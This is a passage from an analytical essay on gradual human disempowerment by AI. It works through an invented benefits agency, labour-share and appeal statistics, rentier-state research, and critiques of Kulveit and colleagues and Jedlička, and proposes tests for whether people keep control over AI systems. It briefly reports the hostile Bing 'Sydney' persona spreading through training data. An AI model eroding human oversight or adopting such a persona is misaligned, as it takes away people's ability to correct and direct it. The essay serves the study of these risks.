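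The definition of control supports this argument up to a point. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* discusses what Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which people may have to give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. A delivery company does not steer its drivers' trucks, and it would probably deliver fewer parcels if it tried. Similarly, a minister who stops worrying about individual claims may get more of what they want from the benefits system as a whole.

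Kulveit replied under the post that its argument depends on whom the AI systems are aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state in general, no human has real power over them, and people merely approve what they propose. If the systems serve one person, such as a president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Kulveit also doubted that formal power would continue to give people real power. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, for example, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. Kings originally had a lot of say in setting the duties and could use the revenue. The authority still works in the king's name, but the monarch now has practically no say in what it collects or how the money is used.

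Another commenter objected that British kings lost their powers through war, execution and the threat of more, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. The post's author asked why leaders would not notice that the state's AI systems were bypassing them and adjust the systems' goals. Kulveit's two options also leave out how most democracies already work, with officials serving whoever holds office, within the law. AI systems could work the same way. Even so, we cannot tell from the obedience of the agency's AI systems whether claimants or voters have gained any influence.

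To distinguish delegation from loss, an analyst needs to look at what people could still do if they changed their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A practical test would ask:

1. Can people detect when an AI system makes a mistake, or when it is pursuing a goal they no longer hold?
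2. Can they take the decision back, in practice as well as in law?
3. Can they do without the AI system for long enough to put something else in its place?

The benefits agency does badly on all three because it has no staff left who could check the AI systems' work or take it over. If it had kept a few hundred officials who reassessed a random sample of claims each month and could pay the most urgent claims by hand, the AI systems would still be doing nearly all the same work, but the arrangement would be much closer to delegation.

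If applied too strictly, the test would classify some harmless arrangements as harmful. A patient under anaesthetic cannot notice the surgeon's mistakes, withdraw consent or manage without the surgeon. But the operation is over in a few hours, and other people can check the surgeon's work and revoke their licence. The test therefore makes more sense when applied to people collectively, over months or years. A modern country cannot do without electricity, but it can replace a power company. Similarly, an agency that could change its AI supplier within a month would keep some influence over the supplier, even if it could never go back to human staff.

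The test also takes people's goals as given. Kulveit argued in the same exchange that culture largely sets people's preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture can shape what people want. If AI systems had persuaded everyone that human checks were pointless, people might still have enough power to pass the test but never use it. An analyst could record what people wanted before they began to rely on AI advice, but people also change their minds for good reasons.

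### Labour share

Labour share is the proportion of economic output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It could indicate people's influence because employers who need people's work have to pay for it. In the United States, it fell to 52.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to the news site GDN Online. It was 65 per cent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab. FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a closely related series, shows a further fall of about 0.4 percentage points in the third quarter (an annual rate of 2.9 per cent).

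Small movements in these figures mean little because statisticians revise them. Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. Hiring Lab then reported a new record low of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, although this was higher than the earlier record, and GDN Online later gave 53.7 per cent for the same quarter. The choice of series matters more than these revisions. Kulveit and colleagues use a series for the whole of GDP and describe the American labour share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. Depending on the series, an analyst could therefore start from a long decline or from none.

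Worldwide, productivity grew five percentage points more than labour income between 2004 and 2024, according to International Labour Organization (ILO) figures in UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024). The ILO's global series now runs to 2025. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the series is a modelled estimate and includes the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work. For example, a farmer who owns a tractor earns from both the work and the tractor, so statisticians have to decide how much of that income to count as labour income.

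Labour share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. GDN Online attributes the long American decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. Human Resources Online's *Global labour income share continues to decline* reports the ILO's finding that nearly 40 per cent of the global fall came in 2020–2022 and that the pandemic was a key driver. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, which would help isolate the cause.

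Labour share measures income rather than influence, even when AI causes it to fall. If citizens owned the AI companies and could direct them, labour share might approach zero while people kept most of their influence. It could also hold steady if a few executives received enormous salaries while everyone else lost their jobs. The American series that has just reached its record low would also miss the benefits agency, because it covers businesses but not government.

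### AI's share of decisions

Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. This measures control more directly than income does, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a decision. Suppose the agency's AI systems decide three million claims a year, while the minister decides on twelve changes to the rules. AI then makes 99.9996 per cent of the decisions, whether or not any of the minister's changes take effect. Counting only major decisions avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose which ones are major.

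The indicator can also understate AI's role. If an official signs whatever the AI system recommends, a survey may record a human decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems alone. Such teams could win on efficiency even if their work reflects different values from the work of people without AI, and every decision would still have a person's name on it. Kulveit and colleagues say that how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence is an open research question.

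### Success of appeals

Appeal outcomes measure whether people can get an institution to correct itself. In Britain, claimants won 60 per cent of the benefit appeals that reached a hearing between April and June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The figure was 67 per cent for Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults, and 45 per cent for Universal Credit.

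Few claimants get as far as a hearing, so these figures make claimants look more powerful than they are. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that tribunals overturned only 3 per cent of initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025 in England and Wales. Claimants first have to ask the department to reconsider, and only 34 per cent of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. The department also conceded 19 per cent of appeals before the hearing, and the tribunal's success rate excludes these cases. The success rate of appeals can therefore be given as 67 per cent of hearings or 3 per cent of initial decisions.

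Delay also makes a successful appeal less valuable. The average case was 37 weeks old when the tribunal closed it, and 129,000 cases were still open at the end of June, 63 per cent more than a year earlier. The invented agency would have much better figures because its appeals system decides every case promptly and correctly.

Its claimants would nevertheless win fewer appeals over time, because the agency would make fewer mistakes. A falling success rate could therefore mean that the service has improved or that appeals staff no longer listen to claimants. Independent reviewers would have to re-decide a sample of the same cases to tell which. Even then, appeals show only whether claimants can get the existing rules applied correctly, because a claimant who thinks the disability test itself is too harsh cannot challenge it through an appeal.

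### Measuring influence directly

The agency could also use the test for delegation to measure its own position. Auditors could plant known errors among the claims and count how many the officials find. They could also time how long a small rule change takes, or ask staff to process a day's claims with the AI systems switched off. These drills would be a better measure of the minister's position than labour share is, although staff who know the date of a drill can prepare for it, and an agency that makes a small change easily may still be unable to make a large one.

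Another approach is to count how many of the changes that ministers announce take effect within, say, two years, and compare the rate before and after automation. This comes closest to the definition of influence as setting goals and achieving them. But ministers stop asking for changes they have learned they cannot get, so an agency whose ministers had given up on reform could have a perfect score. The analyst would also need to know what ministers wanted before their advisers told them it was impossible, perhaps from election manifestos.

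## Describing the starting structure: why institutions depend on people

In the conditioning stage of Archer's cycle, an analyst records what everybody starts with at T1. For gradual disempowerment, the most important item is dependence, the share of an institution's necessary work that it needs people to do. The structural model assumes that dependence protects people. If that assumption is wrong, claimants and voters keep about as much influence as they had before, even after AI systems replace the benefits agency's officials.

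The analyst begins by listing what the institution needs from people, which is usually some mix of work, taxes or other money, military service, compliance and attention. For each need, the analyst asks who supplies it, what they get in return, whether they could withhold it, and whether AI could supply it instead. A bus company, for example, needs drivers, who get wages and can strike. Self-driving buses would end that need. The company also needs passengers to pay fares, and no AI system can ride a bus in their place. But if the city paid it by the mile, the company could run empty buses at a profit.

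An institution's dependence on people can protect them only if they can refuse, leave or do the work badly without being ruined for it. Plantation owners in the American South depended almost completely on the work of enslaved people, and used violence to make refusing it extremely dangerous. Every economy has also depended on women's work, but most countries did not let women vote until the twentieth century.

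### What economies, states and cultures need from people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people are protected because the economy, the state and culture depend on them. The economy needs people as workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and most consumers earn their money by working. Farmers, shippers and baristas therefore supply coffee to strangers, mostly out of self-interest. If AI systems did the work, people would lose their wages and most of their power to get companies to make what they want. They would also lose explicit influence. A boycott by customers with little to spend would put little pressure on companies, and an industry too harmful to attract good staff could use AI systems instead.

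People could remain customers if they owned shares in AI companies, or if the state taxed the companies and shared out the money, though Kulveit and colleagues would still count this as relative disempowerment. The economic argument therefore depends on who owns the AI systems as well as on who does the work. Wages may also be a late warning sign, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues they rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete.

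States need people to pay taxes, serve as police and soldiers, and administer the law. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that states became more inclusive partly because they relied on citizens for labour, money and military service. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to shoot. This limits how much harm the dictator can do to the population they come from. Officials and judges also decide how strictly to apply laws. Governments rely on most people paying taxes and obeying the law voluntarily, because no police force could arrest everyone who refused.

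AI could reduce all of these needs. A treasury could tax AI profits instead of wages, automated surveillance and weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and AI systems could draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to challenge. Losing human discretion would have some benefits, though. Officials can use it to overlook a sympathetic claimant's missed deadline, but they can also abuse it by losing the file of someone they dislike or by taking bribes, which AI systems do not do.

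Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory to describe culture. Ideas and practices spread from person to person, so those that help people, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, tend to spread along with the communities that use them. An idea that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. AI systems that can create, choose and pass on ideas would remove this limit, because an idea could then spread without helping people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small.

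This is the least convincing part of their account. A community has to fail before the limit takes effect, and many harmful practices never destroy the communities that follow them. Foot-binding lasted for about a thousand years in China. Institutions depend more directly on people's attention, since a newspaper closes if nobody reads it. Even if AI systems wrote every article, the newspaper would still need human readers as long as advertisers wanted to reach them. It would stop depending on people only if AI systems became the audience too, for example because they did most of the shopping.

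### Governments that live on oil

Nobody has observed an advanced society that did not need its people, so researchers can test the premise only on societies that needed them less in some respect. Governments with a lot of oil, for example, need less tax from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, meaning income far above what it costs to produce. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition, foreigners pay the rents directly to the state, and only a few people help generate them, while the majority only distribute or use them. Apart from the requirement that the payers be foreign, this definition would also fit a state living on taxes from AI companies.

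Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea using 2,183 country-year observations from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross compared each country's reliance on oil exports with its score five years later on a democracy index from 0 to 10, allowing for income, religion, earlier scores and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This difference fits the dependence premise well, because farms need far more workers than oil wells do, but it could also arise because farming brings in less money for the state.

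However, part of the effect may have nothing to do with dependence. Oil money can pay for secret police, or for jobs and subsidies that keep potential opponents content. Ross also admits in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer significant when the model used country fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with itself at other dates. That comparison removes the influence of lasting traits, such as colonial history, that might explain both a country's oil industry and its dictatorship.

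Haber and Menaldo centred their challenge on this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data from 1800 to 2006, they looked at whether countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. They found this pattern in only eight of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

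Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil became much more so. The dates also mattered. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often.

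That timing supports the rentier theory, because oil began to hinder democracy at about the time governments began to rely on its revenue. The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Even on their more generous assumptions, oil explains only about 3 to 4.5 per cent of the changes in democracy within the countries it affects.

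Later research mostly agrees that oil helps dictatorships survive. According to Ross's *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a robust and nontrivial negative effect on democracy. That meta-analysis, Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, also found that the effect varied considerably between regions and types of institution. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* points out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic.

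Evidence is much weaker for countries that are already democracies, which matter most for gradual disempowerment. Some studies in Ross's review find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and a few find that it harms only poor democracies or those with weak institutions. Norway exported fuel worth 13 per cent of its GDP in 1995 and remained a democracy. All seven local-level studies in the review found that windfalls from oil or similar government transfers helped elected officials stay in office longer. Voters may simply have been grateful for the money, so this doesn't necessarily mean they had lost influence.

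Two experiments come closer to showing how taxation works. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies a large Congolese city that sent property tax collectors to some of its 356 neighbourhoods, chosen at random. Where collectors called, 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points (31 per cent) more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which a "taxation" treatment made people monitor officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not.

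These experiments show that taxed people demand more from a government, but not that the government gives them more. Kulveit and colleagues need both to be true, because they argue that a state listens to people whose money it needs. If taxation only makes people demand more, those who paid no tax could keep their influence by staying politically active for other reasons, as people living on benefits often do.

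Oil states are also a limited guide to AI because they still need human soldiers, officials and teachers. AI might replace all of them, which could make it more dangerous than oil. But oil states have often treated their citizens generously. Some of the studies Ross cites argue that Saudi Arabia and Libya spent oil money on their populations partly to reduce demands for democracy. The evidence from oil is therefore a much better fit for a future in which people live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed than for one in which they cannot afford food.

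### Mass armies and the vote

States have also needed people to fight. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender) traces one version of the argument to the sociologist Stanislav Andreski, who thought cheap rifles made mass conscription possible and so encouraged rulers to extend political rights. Tanks and aircraft later weakened that pressure by making mass armies obsolete. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) adds that a conscript army is effective only if its soldiers are willing to make an effort, which gives the elite a reason to offer them something in return.

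The evidence supports a narrower claim. In *Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues compared the history of conscription and democracy across countries. They found that conscription made governments more likely to give more men the vote, but only during wars, when the conscripts were serving. They found no link between conscription and other kinds of democratisation, and no evidence that conscript armies protected democracies from coups. This is roughly what one would expect if rulers make concessions only when they urgently need people and people know it.

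Fear of revolution may explain more. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to estimate how threatened each government felt. They found robust evidence that governments extended the vote when the threat was greater, and some evidence that war had a similar effect. This fits the dependence premise, because a government that fears revolution depends on its people not to revolt, even though rioters do nothing useful for the state. If the government could easily put down any revolt, it would need its people's consent much less.

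*Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) covers 29 repressive military technologies and all independent countries from 1820 to 2010, and suggests that the spread of these technologies slowed democratisation around the world. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, their summary for a general audience, reports that autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median were only half as likely to democratise as others at the same level of income. This may be the most relevant historical result for the structural model, because an obedient AI system that runs surveillance or weapons would replace the soldiers and police officers who might have changed sides.

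David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, combines these arguments into a claim about competition between states. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud argues that democracy benefited countries because educating people and giving them a say in government made those countries richer and stronger in war. Governments also had to let people move freely so that they could get to work. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud says. Once AI systems do the work and the fighting, a government that restricts its citizens would no longer fall behind other states, and might gain an advantage.

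In *Democracy and International Conflict*, Vesperoni also argues that elites in Britain, France and the United States extended the vote to compete with other countries, but for a different reason. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax that buys weapons, so they vote for more weapons, which makes their country a more formidable opponent. If that was the main reason, elites needed poorer people's votes rather than their work, and AI would not necessarily remove that need. Duvenaud's and Vesperoni's explanations fit much of the same history, so they are hard to tell apart using a few case studies.

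The end of conscription is some evidence against both Andreski and Duvenaud. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. The comparison is not decisive, because both governments still needed those men's work and taxes, but it suggests that people can keep a right long after the need that helped them win it has gone. Across oil, armies and revolutions, there is fairly good evidence that dependence helps people gain rights. But gradual disempowerment requires that people lose established rights when dependence falls, and the evidence for that is thin.

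### People whom institutions do not need

Children, pensioners and people too disabled to work make up a large part of any rich country's population. Institutions need little of their work, yet these people have rights, and governments pay for their schools, pensions and care. Pensioners also have considerable political influence. If being needed by institutions protected people as directly as the structural model assumes, governments under financial pressure would have abandoned these groups long ago.

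A defender of the premise could reply that people who are needed protect those who are not. Parents work and vote, and would not tolerate a state that neglected their children. Children are also future workers, and most workers expect to grow old and know they could become disabled. On this view, pensions exist partly because workers demand them for their parents and their future selves, so pensions would be at risk if workers lost their influence too. Gradual disempowerment could affect nearly everyone at once, so nobody who was still needed would be left to protect the rest.

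The reply is plausible but hard to test, because nearly everyone has relatives or friends who work. One could look at people with few such protectors, like foreigners in distant poor countries. Governments of rich countries hardly need them, and their relatives cannot vote in those rich countries. Most rich countries give them well under one per cent of national income in aid, much less than they spend on their own pensioners. This supports the reply, but the aid also shows that people sometimes help those who have no power over them.

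If AI made the economy much larger, giving people a small share of it might be enough to keep them comfortable. In an economy a hundred times larger, 0.3 per cent would equal 30 per cent of everything produced today. Duvenaud concedes that keeping humans alive may be very cheap and that their property rights may survive, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument. People would still depend on whoever controlled the money. Their position would be like that of someone living on aid from a foreign government, who cannot vote against cuts as a pensioner today can.

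Pensioners' votes count because officials, judges and soldiers carry out the decisions of elected governments. AI systems that obeyed elected governments would do the same. A modeller should therefore not assume that people lose their influence as soon as they stop working. It is safer to assume that people get influence from being needed, as well as from formal rights and other people's goodwill, and that once they are no longer needed, the other two sources are easier to take away.

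### A dependence table for the benefits agency

An analyst can describe the agency's starting structure by dividing its necessary work into parts and estimating how much of each part requires people. The estimate depends on how long the agency has to find a replacement. Here, work requires people if the agency could not get it done within three months of losing them. The numbers in the table are invented.

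| Work | Influence it gave people at T1 | Share of all necessary work | Impossible without people at T1 | Impossible without people at T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in claims | Clerks helped confused claimants with the forms | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Assessing claims | Officials could strike, or apply a cruel rule slowly | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Appeals and fraud | Officials could overlook a missed deadline or warn a newspaper | 20% | 100% | 0% |
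| Policy advice | Economists could tell the minister which reforms would work | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Decisions the law reserves for ministers | The minister could approve or block a change in the rules | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole agency | | 100% | 96% | 6% |

The analyst calculates the whole agency's dependence on people, D, by multiplying each part's share of the work (wᵢ) by the proportion of that part's work that needs people (dᵢ) and adding up the results: D = Σ wᵢdᵢ. At T1, a website already handles a fifth of the work of taking in claims, so the agency's dependence is 96 per cent. At T4, somebody still has to visit the few claimants who cannot use a phone or computer, and only a minister can sign new rules.

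If the agency had a longer time limit of three years to find a replacement, a supplier could already have replaced most of the officials at T1, so dependence would have been low even while people still did nearly all the work. The officials may therefore have started to lose influence once a minister could credibly threaten to buy AI systems, some time before anybody installed them.

The agency also needs money from taxpayers and truthful information from claimants. The analyst should list these needs separately from hours of work, because they can't sensibly be added together. Automating one agency barely changes either need. Claimants can still withhold information, although they would lose their payments if they did, and taxpayers would have to act in very large numbers to have any effect. The country's finances would change only if AI systems replaced people across the whole economy.

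The total can also mislead, because stopping a small part of the work may stop all the rest. At T1, the assessment officials could have halted most new payments by striking, and so could the much smaller staff who took in claims. The 6 per cent that remains at T4 gives people nothing like that power, because most of it is the minister's signature, and the agency goes on paying claimants under the existing rules whether or not the minister signs. Refusing to sign can stop the disability test from becoming harsher, but it cannot get the minister a looser one that the agency has the money and legal authority to apply.

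## Tracing who adopts AI, who resists and what AI systems count as

Between T1 and T4, the benefits agency stopped needing people for most of its work. At each step, some groups wanted the change and had the means to get it, while others lost by it and either failed to stop it or never tried. To study Archer's interaction stage, from T2 to T3, an analyst lists these groups, works out what each could do to the others, and decides whether the AI systems belong on the list.

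### Groups, resources and strategies

The analyst starts from the positions people held at T1 and asks who would gain or lose if the agency automated. A group's resources include whatever it can withhold. The analyst also asks whether the group's members have organised (corporate agents) or merely share a position (primary agents).

The agency's managers want to clear the backlog, and they control hiring and purchasing. The table lists the other main groups, and its last column uses Archer's situational logics.

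| Group | Interest | Resources | Organised? | Strategy towards the managers at T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment officials | Keep their jobs and their discretion | Their work and their knowledge of the rules | Yes, in a union | Compromise: each side needs the other |
| Finance ministry | Cut running costs | The agency's budget | Yes | Compromise: it wants to spend less but needs somebody to pay benefits |
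| AI supplier | Win the contract and keep it | Software and engineers | Yes | Opportunism: neither needs the other yet, but a deal would suit both |
| Disability charity | Protect claimants with unusual cases | Publicity and lawyers | Yes | Elimination: it can do without the managers and wants their project cancelled |
| Claimants with simple claims | Get paid sooner | Votes, and the choice of website or counter | No | None, because they have no organisation to pursue one |

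These strategies change once the supplier has a system that works. The managers used to bargain with the union because its members could stop payments. Now the managers can do without the officials but still find them an obstacle, so Archer's scheme predicts that they will try to remove the officials instead of bargaining. No manager has to become more hostile for this to happen. The finance ministry and the managers move from compromise towards protection. Automation gives the ministry its savings and the managers a shorter queue, so both would lose out if anyone reversed it.

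The officials still need the agency for their pay, but the agency no longer needs them. Archer's four combinations don't fit this one-sided need well, so an analyst should record separately what each side needs from the other. Otherwise, readers of the table would be led to think that the union had stopped wanting a compromise, when it had only lost the means to get one.

Nobody is likely to get exactly what they wanted. Carrigan (2013), in *Human Beings, Social Agents and Social Actors*, quotes Archer's observation that the new positions such struggles create "will bear the marks of compromise and concession". For example, the union might persuade the managers to keep thirty review officers on condition that the officers cannot overrule an AI system. Neither side would have designed that job, so an analyst who assumed that everything at T4 served somebody's purpose would look for a purpose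 that doesn't exist.

### Why organisations adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues identify four pressures on companies. Competition, the most familiar, is weak at the benefits agency because the agency has no rival, but the other three apply there quite well.

One of them is scale. An organisation can copy an AI system in hours, whereas a person needs years of training. Suppose a recession doubles the number of disability claims in six months, and the agency takes two years to train an assessor. The backlog would become a scandal long before new assessors were ready, so the managers might buy AI systems even if these were slightly worse than experienced assessors at judging claims.

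Gaps in regulation also favour AI. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, and their employees pay income tax. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI systems operated in a "regulatory vacuum" by comparison. That was too strong for Europe, where the EU's AI Act classifies systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk, but the difference in tax remains. If an official costs the agency £40,000 a year and £12,000 of that returns to the state in tax, the net cost to the state is £28,000. Assuming that the official finds no other work and the AI supplier pays its taxes abroad, an AI system that does the same work for £35,000 costs the state £7,000 more, but the agency's managers see only their own saving of £5,000.

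The last pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, starts before the technology is ready. When people expect AI to take over a job, employers stop training staff for it and young people stop learning it. The civil service college might close its course on benefit rules because it expects the agency to automate within five years. The agency's remaining officials then make more mistakes and take longer, so the AI systems outperform them, though they might not have outperformed properly trained staff.

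Governments have further reasons of their own to adopt AI. They compete with other states, though this affects armies and industries more than benefits offices. AI systems can also apply a new rule everywhere at once and more consistently. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build up independent power or defy their superiors on grounds of conscience. A minister could reasonably want all of this, but replacing officials with such systems also removes the people whose conscience would have led them to warn the newspapers.

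Claimants may want AI too. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most people cannot get unlimited patience and understanding from others, while AI systems supply both cheaply. Someone who has waited an hour to speak to a hurried official may prefer an AI system that will explain the form five times. AI also becomes harder to avoid as more people and departments use it, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts. A claimant who writes an appeal alone may do worse than one whose AI assistant can draw on every precedent.

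### Jedlička's critique of gradual scenarios

These pressures all push towards automation. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects to this one-sidedness. Jedlička mainly criticises the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI-related harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses.

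Jedlička argues that both scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely. For example, a company might spend its profits from automation on lobbying for weaker rules, and then automate more. Feedback can also work against a change. Layoffs might anger voters, who elect a government that taxes automation, and companies then automate less. Without feedback of this kind, people become "relatively static onlookers" while society slides towards disaster.

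Jedlička attributes the omission to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Archer and Morgan make a similar complaint about theories of the "information society" or "networked society". They say these theories pick out one change and assume that it can transform everything else, because the people with something to lose are always too weak to resist.

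Kulveit and colleagues are somewhat less one-sided than this suggests, since they discuss whether the state could protect people from a drifting economy. They argue that the attempt could backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. They call this shifting the burden. Here they explain why a remedy might fail, but say little about who would demand it or how hard those people would fight for it.

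Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect the process. One is how people interpret AI, since they act on their beliefs about it whether or not those beliefs are true. A healthy bank can fail if its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs, a political movement may follow even if the real cause was bad management.

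Beliefs can lead to organised conflict. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. The benefits agency's supplier would clearly be a loyalist, but a claimant who used to wait three months for a decision and now waits a day might be one too.

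Early choices can also last a long time. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. Jedlička expects some early decisions about AI, such as what companies train it on and whether they let others download their models, to persist in the same way.

Countries will differ as well, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform. The United States relies largely on voluntary standards, China's government controls deployment closely, and the European Union regulates more strictly and gives workers more protection. Jedlička suggests this protection may help Europe absorb job losses without much social tension. If so, resistance to AI might be weakest in the countries that look after displaced workers best.

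Finally, people become attached to AI systems or react against them. In a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues that Jedlička describes, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak but offered warmth and touch, and the robots comforted them while their mothers were away. Psychologists find that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to regain it, a response called reactance. A lonely claimant might become fond of the agency's AI system, while another might resent its polite reminders enough to join a campaign against it.

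Not all of these mechanisms would protect human influence. Attachment and long-lasting early choices would make a loss of influence harder to reverse, and a widespread belief that AI is inevitable could speed up its adoption. Jedlička presents the mechanisms as reasons to expect many possible futures, some of which end in disempowerment. If the critique is read as an argument that disempowerment is unlikely, it depends mostly on conflict and differences between countries.

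### The social singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička proposes that a "social singularity" could come first, a sudden break in society caused by people expecting the technological singularity and acting as if it were already under way. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest does not qualify. It might even prevent the technological singularity, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

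The idea fits a sudden takeover better than gradual disempowerment. People mobilise more easily against a threshold they can see coming, and an obedient benefits system that gets a little better each year has none. Jedlička could answer that workers who lose their jobs will notice, whatever the technology looks like, but the agency's claimants outnumber its officials by thousands to one, and most claimants are better off.

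The proposal is also hard to test, because almost any future would be consistent with the outcomes it allows. Jedlička allows that a social singularity might stop AI, fail to stop it, or provoke a crackdown that strengthens the existing order for decades. Events might even follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt that nobody predicted. These concessions are fair, since historians know that revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them. Jedlička also admits that the paper does not turn its mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios.

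Archer's method can supply part of that procedure by giving each mechanism a place in the cycle. Differences between countries belong at T1, as they did for the English and French schools. Interpretation, conflict, attachment and reactance happen between T2 and T3, and early choices become lasting at T4. An analyst would then have to ask, for example, what claimants believed about the AI systems in the year the agency bought them, instead of noting that beliefs matter in general. The method does not measure how strong each mechanism is, so a forecasting model needs a numerical term for resistance.

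### Whether people can resist once institutions no longer need them

People's ability to resist may depend on the influence they are losing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that unions have less leverage when employers can replace workers with AI, and that protests work less well against a state that needs little cooperation from its citizens and can predict unrest. People would then become less able to resist as the damage became more obvious.

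The most successful union action against AI so far fits this argument. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had leverage because the studios had nobody else to write their scripts. If AI systems could have written good scripts, the strike would have put much less pressure on the studios.

The order in which an organisation automates can also divide its opponents. The benefits agency replaced its claims staff first, and the assessment officials had little reason to strike for them. By the time the managers turned to the assessment office, the union had lost the claims staff, who could have helped most because they could stop most new payments by themselves. The managers had started with the claims office because of its backlog, not to divide the union.

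However, people without economic leverage have sometimes won. British school-leavers had no work to withhold in 2020, yet the government dropped its grading algorithm within days of a public outcry. Australian welfare recipients had even less leverage, but their government agreed to repay them after lawyers challenged the "robodebt" scheme in court. The Swing rioters were poor, mostly unorganised and harshly punished. Jedlička writes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots.

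In each of these cases, people could see the harm, and it was fairly easy to undo. A farmer could go back to threshing by hand because the labourers still lived in the village and knew how. The benefits agency's AI systems rarely make mistakes that cause an outcry, and the agency no longer has the staff to go back. Public anger might still move a government that can change course, but the minister already wants to loosen the disability test and cannot get it done.

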